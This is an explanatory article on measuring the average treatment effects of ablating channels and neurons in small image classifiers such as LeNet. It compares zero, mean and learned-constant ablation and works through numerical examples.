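# Average Treatment Effects of Neurons and Channels, Layer by Layer, in Small Image Classifiers

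## Channels, neurons and treatment effects in a small image classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of additions and multiplications whose constants are learned from labelled pictures. Anyone with a copy of the network can read those constants, but even a small network has tens of thousands of them, and the list alone explains very little. It is more informative to disable one internal part, run the same picture through the network again and measure how much the scores change. The average change over many pictures is the part's average treatment effect, a term from medical and social statistics, and is one measure of how much that part contributes to the output.

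Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, computed average treatment effects for the layers of LeNet, an old, small network that classifies handwritten digits, and drew them as a heatmap. They wanted an alternative to saliency methods, which mark the input pixels that mattered for one decision but don't explain what happens inside the network. The paper also covers much larger networks, but LeNet is small enough that one can disable every part in turn and fit all the results on a page. The LeNet trained for *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025), another study that intervenes on the network's neurons, classified more than 99% of the test digits correctly.

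### One digit through LeNet

*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, 1998) described the original design, LeNet-5. A simplified version is now common, and *Neural Networks* (2017), a tutorial for the PyTorch programming library, gives its full code. A handwritten 7 from MNIST, a public collection of digit images, is a grid of 28 by 28 grey values. The network takes 32 by 32 inputs, so one first resizes the image.

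The first layer, conv1, is convolutional and has six filters. Each filter is a 5 by 5 grid of weights, which are numbers fixed by training. The computer places the filter over a 5 by 5 patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it, and adds up the 25 products and a bias, another trained number. It repeats this at all 28 by 28 positions, moving the filter one pixel at a time. A function called ReLU then replaces every negative result with zero. The resulting map of 784 numbers is a channel, so conv1 has six channels, one per filter.

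A filter uses the same weights at every position, so its channel detects one kind of local pattern wherever it occurs in the image. If the 7 moves two pixels to the right, the pattern in the map moves with it. The whole channel is treated as one part of the network because its 784 numbers all come from applying the same detector at different positions.

Pooling then keeps only the largest number in each 2 by 2 block, which shrinks each map to 14 by 14. The exact position of a feature matters little for recognising a digit. In LeCun's illustration, the end of a roughly horizontal stroke in the upper left, a corner in the upper right and the end of a roughly vertical stroke lower down are enough to identify a seven. The second convolutional layer, conv2, has 16 filters, each spanning all six channels of conv1, so each has 150 weights and a bias. Its maps measure 10 by 10, and a second pooling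 step shrinks them to 5 by 5. The network then joins the 16 maps into a list of 400 numbers.

The remaining layers are fully connected (labeled linear in the code). A neuron in fc1 or fc2 multiplies each output of the previous layer by a separate weight, adds the products and a bias, and applies ReLU, producing one number per image. The layer fc1 has 120 neurons and fc2 has 84. The last layer, fc3, computes ten such weighted sums, one for each digit, without ReLU.

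| Layer | Parts | Numbers per part, for one image | Weights and biases in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 6 channels | 28 × 28 | 156 |
| conv2 | 16 channels | 10 × 10 | 2,416 |
| fc1 | 120 neurons | 1 | 48,120 |
| fc2 | 84 neurons | 1 | 10,164 |
| fc3 | 10 outputs | 1 | 850 |

The word "unit" covers both a channel in a convolutional layer and a neuron in a fully connected one. (LeCun uses it more narrowly, for a single position in a feature map.) LeNet thus has 226 hidden units, which make up very different fractions of their layers' outputs. Each conv1 channel is a sixth of what conv1 passes to the later layers, while each fc1 neuron is one of 120.

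Ahmad and colleagues give two of these counts in their paper, 6 channels for conv1 and 84 neurons for fc2. Diagrams in their supplement number the units from zero and go up to 14 in conv2 and 104 in fc1, so those layers have at least 15 and 105 units. These minimums are consistent with the usual 16 and 120 but don't confirm them. The layer names also match the tutorial's.

LeCun's original has the same four counts, but it uses a scaled hyperbolic tangent instead of ReLU, pools by averaging, and connects most of its 16 second-layer maps to only three or four of the first six. Its 120-unit layer is formally convolutional, but each of its maps is a single number, so each unit can be called either a channel or a neuron. The most important difference for measuring effects is in the output. For each class, LeNet-5 computes a distance between the 84 values of the last hidden layer and a stored pattern,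 and a large distance means a poor match. Removing a unit that helps the class therefore raises the output, whereas in the modern version it lowers the output, because a high output there means a good match.

The ten outputs of the modern version are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and the digit with the highest logit is the network's answer. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all ten. Suppose that the logit for 7 is 10, the logit for 2 is 4 and the other eight are 0. Softmax then gives 7 a probability of 99.7%. If disabling a unit lowers the logit for 7 to 8 and leaves the rest unchanged, the probability falls only to 97.9%. Ahmad and colleagues measure effects on the logits, where such a change is easier to see. However, adding the same amount to all ten logits leaves every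 probability unchanged, so a lower logit for 7 does not by itself mean a lower probability for 7.

### Potential outcomes and their average

Statisticians define the effect of a treatment using two potential outcomes for each subject, one with the treatment and one without it. The individual treatment effect is the first minus the second. If a patient's blood pressure would be 128 with a drug and 140 without it, the drug's effect on that patient is −12. The average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean of the individual effects over a group. Jerzy Neyman proposed potential outcomes for randomised experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin later extended the idea to studies without randomisation.

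In an image classifier, the subject is an image, the treatment is disabling one unit, and the outcome is a logit. Let y₁(x) be the logit of 7 for image x with the unit disabled, and y₀(x) the same logit from the intact network, the control. The treatment effect on that image is y₁(x) − y₀(x). Suppose three images of a 7 have intact logits of 10, 12 and 9, and logits of 7, 12 and 10 with the unit disabled. The effects are −3, 0 and +1, and their average, the ATE, is −0.67, so the unit raised the logit of 7 on average. The ATE alone does not show that the unit had no effect on the second image and lowered the logit on the third.

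There is still a good reason to average. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, point out that the effect on a single input depends on everything else in that input. One of their examples is f(a, b) = ab, where raising a from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output when b is 5 and 100 when b is 100. Neither figure alone is the effect of a, but a mean over the values that b actually takes is at least a well-defined summary.

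In the supplement to their paper, Ahmad and colleagues write the average as

ATE = E[y | do(z₁)] − E[y | do(z₀)]

where E stands for the expected value, z₁ for the removal of a connection and z₀ for doing nothing. They take the mean over images of one class.

The symbol do(·), which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that a variable is set to a value rather than observed to have it. Suppose a channel in conv2 produces large numbers wherever an image has a horizontal stroke. To apply do(·), one takes the images of sevens, sets the channel to zero, and lets the later layers compute the logit for 7. The pixels and the other 15 channels of conv2 stay the same, so any change in the logit comes from the channel. An ordinary conditional expectation would instead average the logit for 7 over the test images on which the channel happens to be zero everywhere. That average would be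 low, but chiefly because the selection would consist of images that aren't sevens, such as upright 1s.

### The network as a structural causal model

The do-operator has an exact meaning only within a model of what determines what. In Pearl's theory this is a structural model, which consists of two sets of variables, U and V, and a set of functions that assign each variable in V its value. The variables in U come from outside the model and are the only source of randomness. Intervening on a variable in V means replacing its function with a constant and leaving every other function unchanged.

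A feedforward network, in which signals run from input to output without loops, has this form, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1. Each neuron after the input layer is a variable that the network computes as a function of the neurons in the layer before it. The input values depend on outside variables, which for MNIST can be thought of as the writer's hand, the pen and the scanner. LeNet adds no randomness after the pixels, so the same image always yields the same logits. A channel can be treated as a group of variables on which one intervenes all at once. Networks with feedback, such as recurrent networks, have to be unrolled into a sequence of time steps before the proposition applies.

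Chattopadhyay and colleagues call this reading trivial, and they are right, because a programmer specified the network's connections. In medicine or economics, finding out which variable acts on which is the hard part. The proposition justifies using causal language about the network's computation, but not about the world that the images came from. An ATE can establish that a channel raises LeNet's score for 7, but it gives no information about what makes a mark on paper a seven.

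They study the effect of single input values, such as pixels, on the output, so they substitute the functions into one another until only inputs and outputs remain. They also have to assume that the inputs do not cause one another. To study the effect of a channel or a neuron, one instead keeps the hidden layers in the model, since the variable of interest is in one of them. The assumption about pixels is then unnecessary too, because every pixel keeps its value from a real image.

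### What changes when the patient is an image

A doctor can give a patient a drug or withhold it, but cannot observe both outcomes for the same patient. Medical researchers therefore assign the treatment at random and compare the mean outcomes of the two groups. In a neural network, an experimenter can observe both potential outcomes by running an image through the intact network, disabling a unit, running the same image again and then restoring the unit, so each image serves as its own control.

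Randomisation would make the estimate less accurate. Suppose coin flips put only the second of the three invented sevens from above in the treatment group. Its treated logit is 12 and the other two untreated logits average 9.5, so the estimated effect of disabling the unit is an increase of 2.5. The true average effect, calculated from all six logits, is −0.67.

Computing the full record for LeNet takes little time. Each image needs one intact run and one more for each of the 226 hidden units, so 100 images take 22,700 runs. Ahmad and colleagues report that their own procedure, which works backwards through the layers and selects connections as it goes, took 23 seconds for one MNIST class with 100 images on one Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card.

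In a trained network, only the choice of images is left to chance. The ATE is exact for a fixed set of 100 sevens, but it is only an estimate for handwritten sevens in general, since another hundred would give a somewhat different number. The significance tests that Ahmad and colleagues run on their effects address this uncertainty, but not the variation that comes from training. A LeNet trained again from a different random start has different weights, and its channel 4 may have nothing in common with channel 4 of the first network.

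As in medical statistics, the treatment of one subject must not affect the outcome of another. A vaccine trial violates this condition when vaccinated people stop infecting their unvaccinated neighbours. LeNet meets it because the network computes each image's output separately, even when a program processes images in batches. Larger classifiers often contain batch normalisation, a step that rescales each channel by its mean and spread. In training mode, the step calculates both figures from the images in the current batch. Disabling a channel for one image then changes the figures used for the others, and even an image's intact logit depends on which other images are in the batch. In evaluation mode, the step uses fixed figures stored during training, which avoids the problem, so effects in such a network should be measured in that mode. The tutorial's LeNet has no batch normalisation, so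 either mode is safe.

The same condition also requires the treatment to be one definite thing. A trial of a drug is hard to interpret if some patients get twice the dose. "Disabling a unit" is not specific enough, because it could mean setting the unit's output to zero, replacing that output with a typical value or cutting some of the unit's outgoing connections, and each choice defines a different effect.

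## What it means to remove or weaken a unit

Ahmad and colleagues remove or weaken a unit by multiplying the weight on each of its outgoing connections by a number β, leaving every other weight as trained. Setting β to 0 stops the unit's signal from reaching the next layer, values between 0 and 1 weaken the signal, and β = 1 leaves the network unchanged. The LeNet heatmap shows effects for β = 0. They used intermediate values only to check how stable the selection of units is.

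### Cutting connections and silencing a unit

Setting a unit's activation to a chosen value is a node intervention, and changing the weight of a connection is an edge intervention. Edge interventions are rarer in causal inference, as Ahmad and colleagues note in their supplement, but they help when only part of a signal has direct consequences.

Multiplying all of a unit's outgoing weights by a factor β has the same effect on later layers as multiplying its activation by β. Unit j contributes to the weighted sum of neuron i in the next layer only through the product w_ij·a_j, where a_j is the unit's activation and w_ij is the weight on the connection, and (βw_ij)·a_j = w_ij·(βa_j). Setting every outgoing weight to zero therefore has the same effect on later layers as setting the activation to zero.

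Cutting only some of a unit's outgoing connections can have the opposite effect from silencing the unit, so the choice of intervention can determine whether the unit appears to raise or lower the logit. For example, if a unit u with activation 2 feeds two neurons, p = ReLU(u) and q = ReLU(2u), and the logit is 10 + p − q, then the intact logit is 10 + 2 − 4 = 8. Silencing the unit gives a logit of 10, a treatment effect of +2. Cutting only the connection to p gives 10 + 0 − 4 = 6, an effect of −2. No activation of u could produce p = 0 and q = 4 together, because p is zero only when u is zero or negative, and q would then be zero too.

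The published LeNet effects are partly of this selective kind. Below the last hidden layer, Ahmad and colleagues cut only a unit's connections to the units they have already selected in the layer above. In fc2, cutting only a neuron's connection to the logit for 7 changes that logit as much as removing the whole neuron would, because the neuron reaches it through that one connection. But the other nine logits keep the neuron's contribution, so the probability of a 7 after softmax can still differ between the two methods.

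### What disappears with a channel and what stays

An fc2 neuron has 10 outgoing weights and an fc1 neuron has 84. A conv1 channel has 400, because each of the 16 filters in conv2 has a 5 by 5 slice of weights for it. A conv2 channel has 3,000, because each of its 25 pooled values has a separate weight to each of the 120 neurons in fc1.

Removing a channel deletes its whole map. A conv1 channel that detects horizontal strokes responds to both the bar at the top of a 7 and the base of a 2. If responses near the top raise the logit for 7 and responses near the bottom lower it, the measured effect is only their net result. Edge interventions on conv1 cannot separate the two, because the same 25 weights apply at every position. They could in conv2, where each position has its own weights to fc1. Measuring what a conv1 channel contributes at one place requires setting only that part of its map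 to zero.

Setting a unit's activation to zero also removes the effect of its bias, since the activation already includes that bias. Zeroing only the incoming weights would leave a unit with a positive bias sending that constant to the next layer. The next layer's biases don't change, although they were learned while the unit was still active.

In LeNet, only ReLU and pooling lie between a channel and the next layer's weights, and both leave zeros unchanged. *Domino Saliency Metrics* (2022), a study of how to choose channels for pruning, points out that batch normalisation does not leave zeros unchanged. If a channel's stored mean is −1, its spread is 1 and the layer adds a trained shift of 0.5, a zero becomes (0 + 1)/1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Zeroing that channel before normalisation therefore sends the next layer a uniform map of 1.5s. Cutting the channel's outgoing weights avoids this problem because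 the cut comes after the normalisation, but the stored means in the next layer's normalisation still include the removed channel's usual contribution.

### Half the signal, half the effect?

Between fc2 and the logits, the effect of weakening a neuron is proportional to the fraction of its signal removed. A neuron with activation a and weight w adds wa to the logit, so halving its signal changes the logit half as much as removing it. In earlier layers the signal passes through at least one more ReLU, and the effect can be far from proportional. Suppose a unit has activation u = 1 and the next neuron computes the output, h = ReLU(2u − 1), which is 1 when the unit is intact. Multiplying u by β = 0.75 lowers the output to 0.5, and β = 0.5 lowers it to 0, so removing the unit altogether has no further effect. If instead h = ReLU(1 − 2u), the intact output is 0, halving u leaves it at 0, and removing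 the unit raises it to 1.

Weakening a unit also leaves its information in place. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, reserve the term total ablation for replacements that are independent of the input. Setting the activation to zero meets this definition, but halving it does not, since the halved value still varies from image to image and a later layer could in principle recover the original by doubling it. A test at β = 0.5 therefore measures how much the output depends on the strength of the signal, not how the network performs without it. Factors above 1 amplify the signal. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of hazard assessment in a model that processes images and text, includes such values when it multiplies chosen activations by a factor s.

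### Four substitutes for the missing signal

Multiplying by β = 0 always puts zero in place of the activation. Other substitutes require setting the activation directly. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a review, lists zero, the unit's mean over a dataset and its value on a different input as the most common choices. Li and Janson add a learned constant, which they call optimal ablation. They search for the constant a* that minimises

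E[L(M(X, a*), M(X))]

where M(X) is the intact network's output, M(X, a*) is the output with the unit fixed at a*, and L is a measure of the discrepancy between them. The search starts from the mean and proceeds by gradient descent. No total ablation can have a smaller average discrepancy. A random substitute that is independent of the image is a mixture of constants, and none of those constants does better than a*.

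The choice matters most for a unit that is almost never zero. For example, an fc2 neuron might have an activation between 6 and 12 on all test digits, with an average of 8. On three images of a 7, its activation is 9, 10 and 11, and its weight to the logit for 7 is 0.5.

| Substitute | Value | Effects on the three sevens | ATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −4.5, −5, −5.5 | −5 |
| Mean over all digits | 8 | −0.5, −1, −1.5 | −1 |
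| Value from a random digit | 8 on average | vary with the draw | −1 expected |
| Mean over the sevens | 10 | +0.5, 0, −0.5 | 0 |
| Constant learned on the sevens, squared error in this logit | 10 | +0.5, 0, −0.5 | 0 |

The neuron adds at least 3 to the logit for 7 on every digit, and 4 on average. Only the amount above 3, which averages 1, distinguishes the sevens. Zeroing the neuron removes both this amount and the constant 3. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that, for components of language models, zero ablation removes the average and the variation around it, while mean ablation removes only the variation.

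The constant part of a unit's output acts as a bias, and some pruning methods treat it as one. *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) describes how to remove a constant unit without changing the network's output, by adding the unit's contribution to the next layer's biases. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (2025) removes units that vary little and adds their mean contributions to the biases in the same way. Mean ablation is thus equivalent to zeroing the unit and adding its mean contribution to the next layer's biases. In fc2, the ATEs under zero and mean ablation differ by the weight times the mean, here 0.5 × 8 = 4.

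The zeros at the bottom of the table are misleading because they result from the choice of reference set. Fixing any fc2 neuron at its mean over the same sevens used to measure the effect gives an ATE of exactly zero, because deviations from the mean cancel and the neuron's connection to the logit is linear. This happens even if the neuron is active only on sevens, since its usual value for a seven preserves the evidence for a seven. The reference set must therefore include other digits. A learned constant has the same weakness when fitted on a single class. Under squared error in one logit, it equals the mean, and *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) derives broader conditions under which the mean is the best constant for a pruned unit, including when the loss gradients vanish at the unit's activations.

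All the figures in the table are correct. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the result of such an experiment as an average over stated distributions of inputs and interventions, so changing either distribution changes the claim. The −5 is the change in the logit when the neuron is silenced, and the −1 is the change when the neuron stops distinguishing sevens from other digits.

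### A control made of other interventions

The average causal effect of Chattopadhyay and colleagues needs no intact run at all. They set an input x to a value α and subtract a baseline:

ACE(α) = E[y | do(x = α)] − baseline

The baseline is the average of this expected output over values of x drawn uniformly between its lowest and highest values. It was chosen because attribution methods with a fixed reference, such as zero, can change their results when a constant is added to all inputs. It also makes the effect zero at every α if the expected output does not depend on x.

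The formula also works for a hidden neuron. For the neuron in the table, uniform draws between 6 and 12 average 9, so the ACE is 0.5 × (α − 9). It is +0.5 at α = 10 and −1.5 at α = 6, and α = 0 lies outside the range. If the range is instead set to 0 to 12, because ReLU permits zero, the average draw is 6 and the ACE at α = 10 rises to +2, even though the network is the same. Uniform draws also give an activation that occurs once in a thousand images the same weight as a typical one, although Chattopadhyay and colleagues allow a more realistic distribution where one is known. An advantage of the measure is that it gives a curve over α, which would reveal the thresholds that a single removal misses.

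Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all the usual substitutes on one such scale. (The first author is Areeb Ahmad, not the Ola Ahmad of the LeNet study.) They pair inputs from opposite classes. A unit's activation on the original input is a dose of +1, its activation on the paired input is −1, and the midpoint is 0. If the neuron from the table has an activation of 11 on a seven and 7 on a two, replacing the 11 with the mean over all digits is a dose of −0.5, and replacing it with zero is a dose of −4.5. In four language models that judged statements true or false, the contributions of later components changed almost linearly with the dose between +1 and −1 and levelled off beyond −1. Whether LeNet behaves similarly is an open question, but the scale shows how far zero can be from a unit's ordinary values.

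### Evidence on the choice of substitute

Replacing a unit's output with zero should have about the same effect as replacing it with its mean when that mean is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found this pattern in language models. It removed the 1% of units most responsive to a grammatical rule and compared the accuracy lost with each substitute. The correlation between the two losses was 0.988 to 0.999 in five models with mean activations near zero, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose means often differ clearly from zero. LeNet resembles GPT-2 in this respect, because a ReLU unit can't output negative numbers and so has a positive mean unless it never responds.

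Other comparisons favour the mean over zero. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well ablating one component at a time ranks the components that can stand in for others in GPT-2 small, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.603 with zero, 0.691 with values from other inputs and 0.753 with the mean. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the usual objection to zero, that nothing makes it a neutral value for a component of a language model.

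That reason is weaker for ReLU networks, where every unit whose weighted sum is negative outputs zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, studied a small fully connected network on MNIST and two convolutional networks on colour photographs, all with ReLU. They found that fixing a unit at its mean did more damage than fixing it at zero, and used zero from then on. This is probably because many of these units output zero most of the time. If a channel outputs 5 on a tenth of the images and 0 on the rest, its mean is 0.5, so mean ablation raises its output from 0 to 0.5 on nine tenths of the images. Such a unit is usually at zero, unlike the neuron in the table, which never is. The share of images on which a unit is exactly zero is therefore worth recording next to its ATE.

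### Lost information or an unusual signal

The main objection to zeroing is that it can give later layers a combination of activations that never occurred in training. This happens if a neuron that normally outputs about 10 on a seven outputs 0 while its neighbours respond normally. The later layers' output may then change because information is missing, which Li and Janson call deletion, or because the combination is abnormal, which they call spoofing. The ATE includes both effects. Li and Janson argue that any damage beyond that of the learned constant must be spoofing, since the constant also contains no information about the particular input. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences that the model completes with one of two names. For the median component, the learned constant caused 11.1% of the damage caused by zero, 33.0% of that caused by the mean, and 17.7% of that caused by values from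 other inputs.

On this reading, most of the effect that zero ablation measured there did not come from lost information. But the constant was learned on that one kind of sentence, so it can supply whatever the component contributes to all such sentences. If that contribution should count, the learned constant understates the component's effect, just as the mean over the sevens did for the fc2 neuron.

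Using real activations from another image does not guarantee a normal state either. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations of two units fill a disc of radius 1, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. Every such mixture is a natural state only if the natural states fill a box, meaning that each unit can take any of its values whatever the others do.

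Grant and colleagues argue that the deviation caused by such an intervention is harmless to many claims if the later layers do not respond to it, and harmful if it activates a pathway that the network never uses on natural inputs. Zeroing a single neuron produces a deviation in only one direction, so a non-zero effect proves that the later layers respond to it, and the first condition fails. The two cases are also hard to tell apart in practice because, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) observes, nobody knows which interventions on a real network work for the right reason.

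One response is to make a weaker claim. *Thinking Sparks!* treats a large performance drop after zeroing only as evidence that the model needs the component under complete removal, and does not treat the size of the drop as a faithful measure of the component's normal role. This is enough for deciding which channels to prune, since the pruned network will run in that abnormal state.

*The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) avoids abnormal states by changing the input. Starting from a real input, the method calculates how the neuron's activation depends on each input value, moves the input by the smallest step that lowers the activation at the required rate, and repeats this until the activation is zero. The network can produce every state along the way. However, the other neurons change as well, including those in the same layer. Bleher uses these joint changes to find neurons that belong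 together, but because of them, the final change in a logit can't be attributed to one neuron. The path can also get stuck where a ReLU switches on or off. The tests so far cover networks with two inputs and at most eight hidden neurons. A state that the network can produce also need not be one that a digit produces. To silence the neuron from the table, the method would have to leave the range of normal digits, and even then it might not reach zero.

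A more practical reply is to measure how much damage an arbitrary signal of the same size would do. Kousar and Zia (2026) did this for whole blocks of image classifiers in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, using 50,000 photographs. They replaced a block's output with its mean and recorded the loss of accuracy. Then they applied a change of exactly the same size at the same point, but shuffled among the channels so that it no longer matched what the block had computed. In the smallest version of MambaVision, a classifier that combines two types of block, replacing one block's output with its mean lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. The shuffled change lowered it by practically the same amount, with an average difference between −0.044 and +0.016 points (90% interval). The loss thus depended mainly on where the change was made. In DeiT-Small,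 which uses only attention blocks, replacing the output with its mean lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled change did, so the test can detect lost content where it matters.

The shuffled signal can itself be abnormal. In DeiT-Small's first layer it caused a loss of 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the mean, so Kousar and Zia also ran a version that flips signs but keeps each channel's magnitude. They also tried substituting values from other images. In the smallest MambaVision, this gave almost the same ranking of the 12 blocks as the mean did (a rank correlation of 0.96) but did more damage in seven of them. A larger loss is expected because the difference between two random images is typically √2 times as large as the difference between one image and the mean.

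A single neuron has no channels to shuffle, but comparable controls exist. *FearCaut-Qwen* pairs each chosen neuron with another from the same layer whose mean absolute activation is within 10% of its own, and scales both by the same factor. In LeNet's fc2, one could compare each neuron with whichever of the other 83 have similar activations. If silencing those neurons lowers the logit for 7 just as much, the drop is typical of losing a signal of that strength in that layer and gives no reason to single out the original neuron.

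## The average effect of one unit on an output

With many units and ten classes, the treatment effect and its average need a label for each. Let z_k(x) be the intact network's logit for class k on image x, and let z_k(x, j off) be the logit for the same image when unit j outputs zero. The treatment effect is

TE_jk(x) = z_k(x, j off) − z_k(x)

and the average over n images is

ATE_jk = (TE_jk(x₁) + … + TE_jk(xₙ)) / n

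A negative ATE means the unit was raising the logit. Ahmad and colleagues subtract in the same order, but some studies reverse it, so a positive ATE can mean a helpful unit in one paper and a harmful one in another.

Averaging the logits in each state and then subtracting the averages gives the same ATE. The per-image effects are still worth keeping because a significance test depends on how much they vary. Each unit has one ATE for every logit, so LeNet's 226 hidden units have 2,260 ATEs on a given set of images.

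### An exact formula for the last hidden layer

For the 84 neurons of fc2, one can calculate the ATE without removing anything. The logit for class k is

z_k(x) = b_k + w_k1·a_1(x) + … + w_k84·a_84(x)

where b_k is the bias, a_j(x) is the activation of neuron j and w_kj is the weight from that neuron to the logit. Setting a_j to zero deletes one term and leaves the others alone. Therefore

TE_jk(x) = −w_kj·a_j(x)

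ATE_jk = −w_kj·ā_j

where ā_j is the neuron's mean activation over the images. One intact run per image supplies the 84 means, and multiplying them by the weights of fc3 gives all 840 ATEs of the layer.

Since ReLU never outputs a negative number, the weight alone determines the sign of the ATE. On any image, a neuron with a positive weight to the logit for 7 either raises that logit or leaves it unchanged. A different set of images can change the size of the ATE, or make it zero if the neuron outputs zero on all of them, but can't reverse its sign.

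The ATEs of the whole layer also have a known total. Adding the formula up over all 84 neurons gives

sum of ATE_jk over j = −(z̄_k − b_k)

where z̄_k is the mean logit. The bias drops out because no neuron carries it. If the mean logit for 7 is 10.5 and the bias is 0.5, the ATEs add up to −10, an average of −0.12 per neuron. If the neurons with negative weights account for +6, the rest must account for −16. The total is a useful check on an experiment, since a set of fc2 effects that doesn't match it points to a mistake in the code.

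### Why the formula fails in earlier layers

An fc1 neuron has no weight to the logit. It reaches the logit through the fc2 neurons, and each of those passes a change on only while it is active. Let v_ij be the weight from fc1 neuron j to fc2 neuron i. If removing neuron j doesn't switch any fc2 neuron on or off, its effect on image x is

TE_jk(x) = −a_j(x) · (sum of w_ki·v_ij over the fc2 neurons i that are active on x)

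The sum in brackets acts as the neuron's weight to the logit, but it covers different fc2 neurons on different images. The same fc1 neuron can therefore raise the logit for one image of a 7 and lower it for another, so the ATE is no longer a fixed weight times a mean activation. If removing the fc1 neuron switches an fc2 neuron on or off, only part of the change in the fc2 neuron's input reaches its output, and this formula is wrong. Pooling adds another kind of switch in the convolutional layers, because removing a conv1 channel can change which of four neighbouring values in a conv2 map is the largest.

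For the same reason, the sum of the units' effects can differ from the effect of removing them all together. Suppose two units both have activation 1, the next neuron computes h = ReLU(u₁ + u₂ − 1), and the logit equals h. The intact logit is 1, and removing either unit lowers it to 0, so the two effects add up to −2. But removing both units also lowers the logit to 0, so their joint effect is only −1. The sum can also be smaller in magnitude than the joint effect when one unit can compensate for the loss of another.

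### Rescaling a unit

The size of a unit's activation and the size of its weights are simpler indicators of its importance, but unlike the ablation effect, both depend on an arbitrary scale. For any positive c, ReLU(c·s) = c·ReLU(s), so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by c multiplies its activation by c. Dividing its outgoing weights by c then cancels the change, because (w/c)·(c·a) = w·a. The next layer receives the same input as before, so the network's outputs stay the same on every image. Removing the unit also takes away the same signal as before, so all its ATEs stay the same.

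For example, over all digits, the fc2 neuron with a mean activation of 8 and a weight of 0.5 to the logit for 7 has an ATE of −4. With c = 10, its mean activation becomes 80 and its weight 0.05, but its ATE is still −4. The neuron would move up in a ranking by activation and down in a ranking by weight, even though the network behaves exactly as before.

The same holds for channels, since max pooling also preserves a positive factor. It also holds for mean ablation, because the mean grows with the activation. It doesn't hold when the activation is replaced with a fixed non-zero value such as 1, or for the hyperbolic tangent in LeCun's original network, which flattens large values.

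Doubling all the weights and biases of fc3 doubles the logits and every ATE without changing any decisions. Comparisons between networks therefore require relative effects.

### Four images and three neurons

A large effect on a logit need not change any decision. Suppose that a classifier has two classes, A and B, and three neurons in its last hidden layer:

logit A = 0.25 + h1 + 0.5·h2 − 0.75·h3

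logit B = h1

On four images of class A, h1 is always 2, h3 is always 1, and h2 is 4, 0, 4 and 0. Logit A is then 0.25 + 2 + 2 − 0.75 = 3.5 on images 1 and 3, and 1.5 on images 2 and 4. Logit B is 2 on all four images, so the classifier gets only images 1 and 3 right.

| Neuron removed | Logits A and B, images 1 and 3 | Logits A and B, images 2 and 4 | ATE on logit A | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
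| None | 3.5 and 2 | 1.5 and 2 | | 50% |
| h1 | 1.5 and 0 | −0.5 and 0 | −2 | 50% |
| h2 | 1.5 and 2 | 1.5 and 2 | −1 | 0% |
| h3 | 4.25 and 2 | 2.25 and 2 | +0.75 | 100% |

The three ATEs add up to −2.25, as they should, since this is the bias (0.25) minus the mean of logit A (2.5). The ATE of h1 is the largest in magnitude, but removing h1 changes no decision because it lowers logit B by 2 as well. Removing h2 has half the effect on logit A but ruins the classifier, since h2 is the only neuron that ever puts A ahead of B. Removing h3 has a small positive effect on logit A, which corrects two errors, because h3 lowers that logit just enough for the classifier to label images 2 and 4 as B.

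### A shift that softmax ignores

Adding the same amount t to every logit multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of softmax by e^t, which cancels. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, used this to manipulate Grad-CAM's maps without changing the class probabilities. Grad-CAM uses gradients to mark the image regions behind a score. In VGG19, a large classifier of photographs, they summed the activations in the top left corner of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by ten and added the result to every logit. Grad-CAM applied to the logits then highlighted the top left corner whether the picture showed a soccer ball or a dog. Its maps did not change when they applied it to the probabilities.

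Ablation effects on logits have the same weakness. In the altered VGG19, removing a channel from that pooling layer would lower every logit by ten times the channel's corner activation, on top of the removal's original effect. Further training would not remove the added connection, because it does not affect the loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

How large such shifts are in an ordinary LeNet depends on how it was trained. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the weight from an fc2 neuron to class k is (p_k − y_k)·a, where p_k is the class's probability and y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Over the ten classes these gradients add up to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of a neuron's ten outgoing weights, and the shift common to all logits is left over from the random starting values. PyTorch draws those values between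 −0.109 and 0.109 for a layer with 84 inputs, so their average over ten classes is typically about 0.02. For a neuron with an activation of 8, the common shift is then about 0.16, which is small beside an effect of −4. (Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, shrinks it further. Optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step for each weight separately, can change the sum.)

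An exact copy of h1 is thus unlikely in the fc2 layer of a LeNet trained by plain gradient descent. A neuron more plausibly raises the logits for two similar digits equally and lowers the other eight. For example, a neuron that responds to a long downward stroke on the right might add 3 to the logits for both 7 and 9. Its ATE on the logit for 7 would be large, but it would not help the network distinguish a 7 from a 9.

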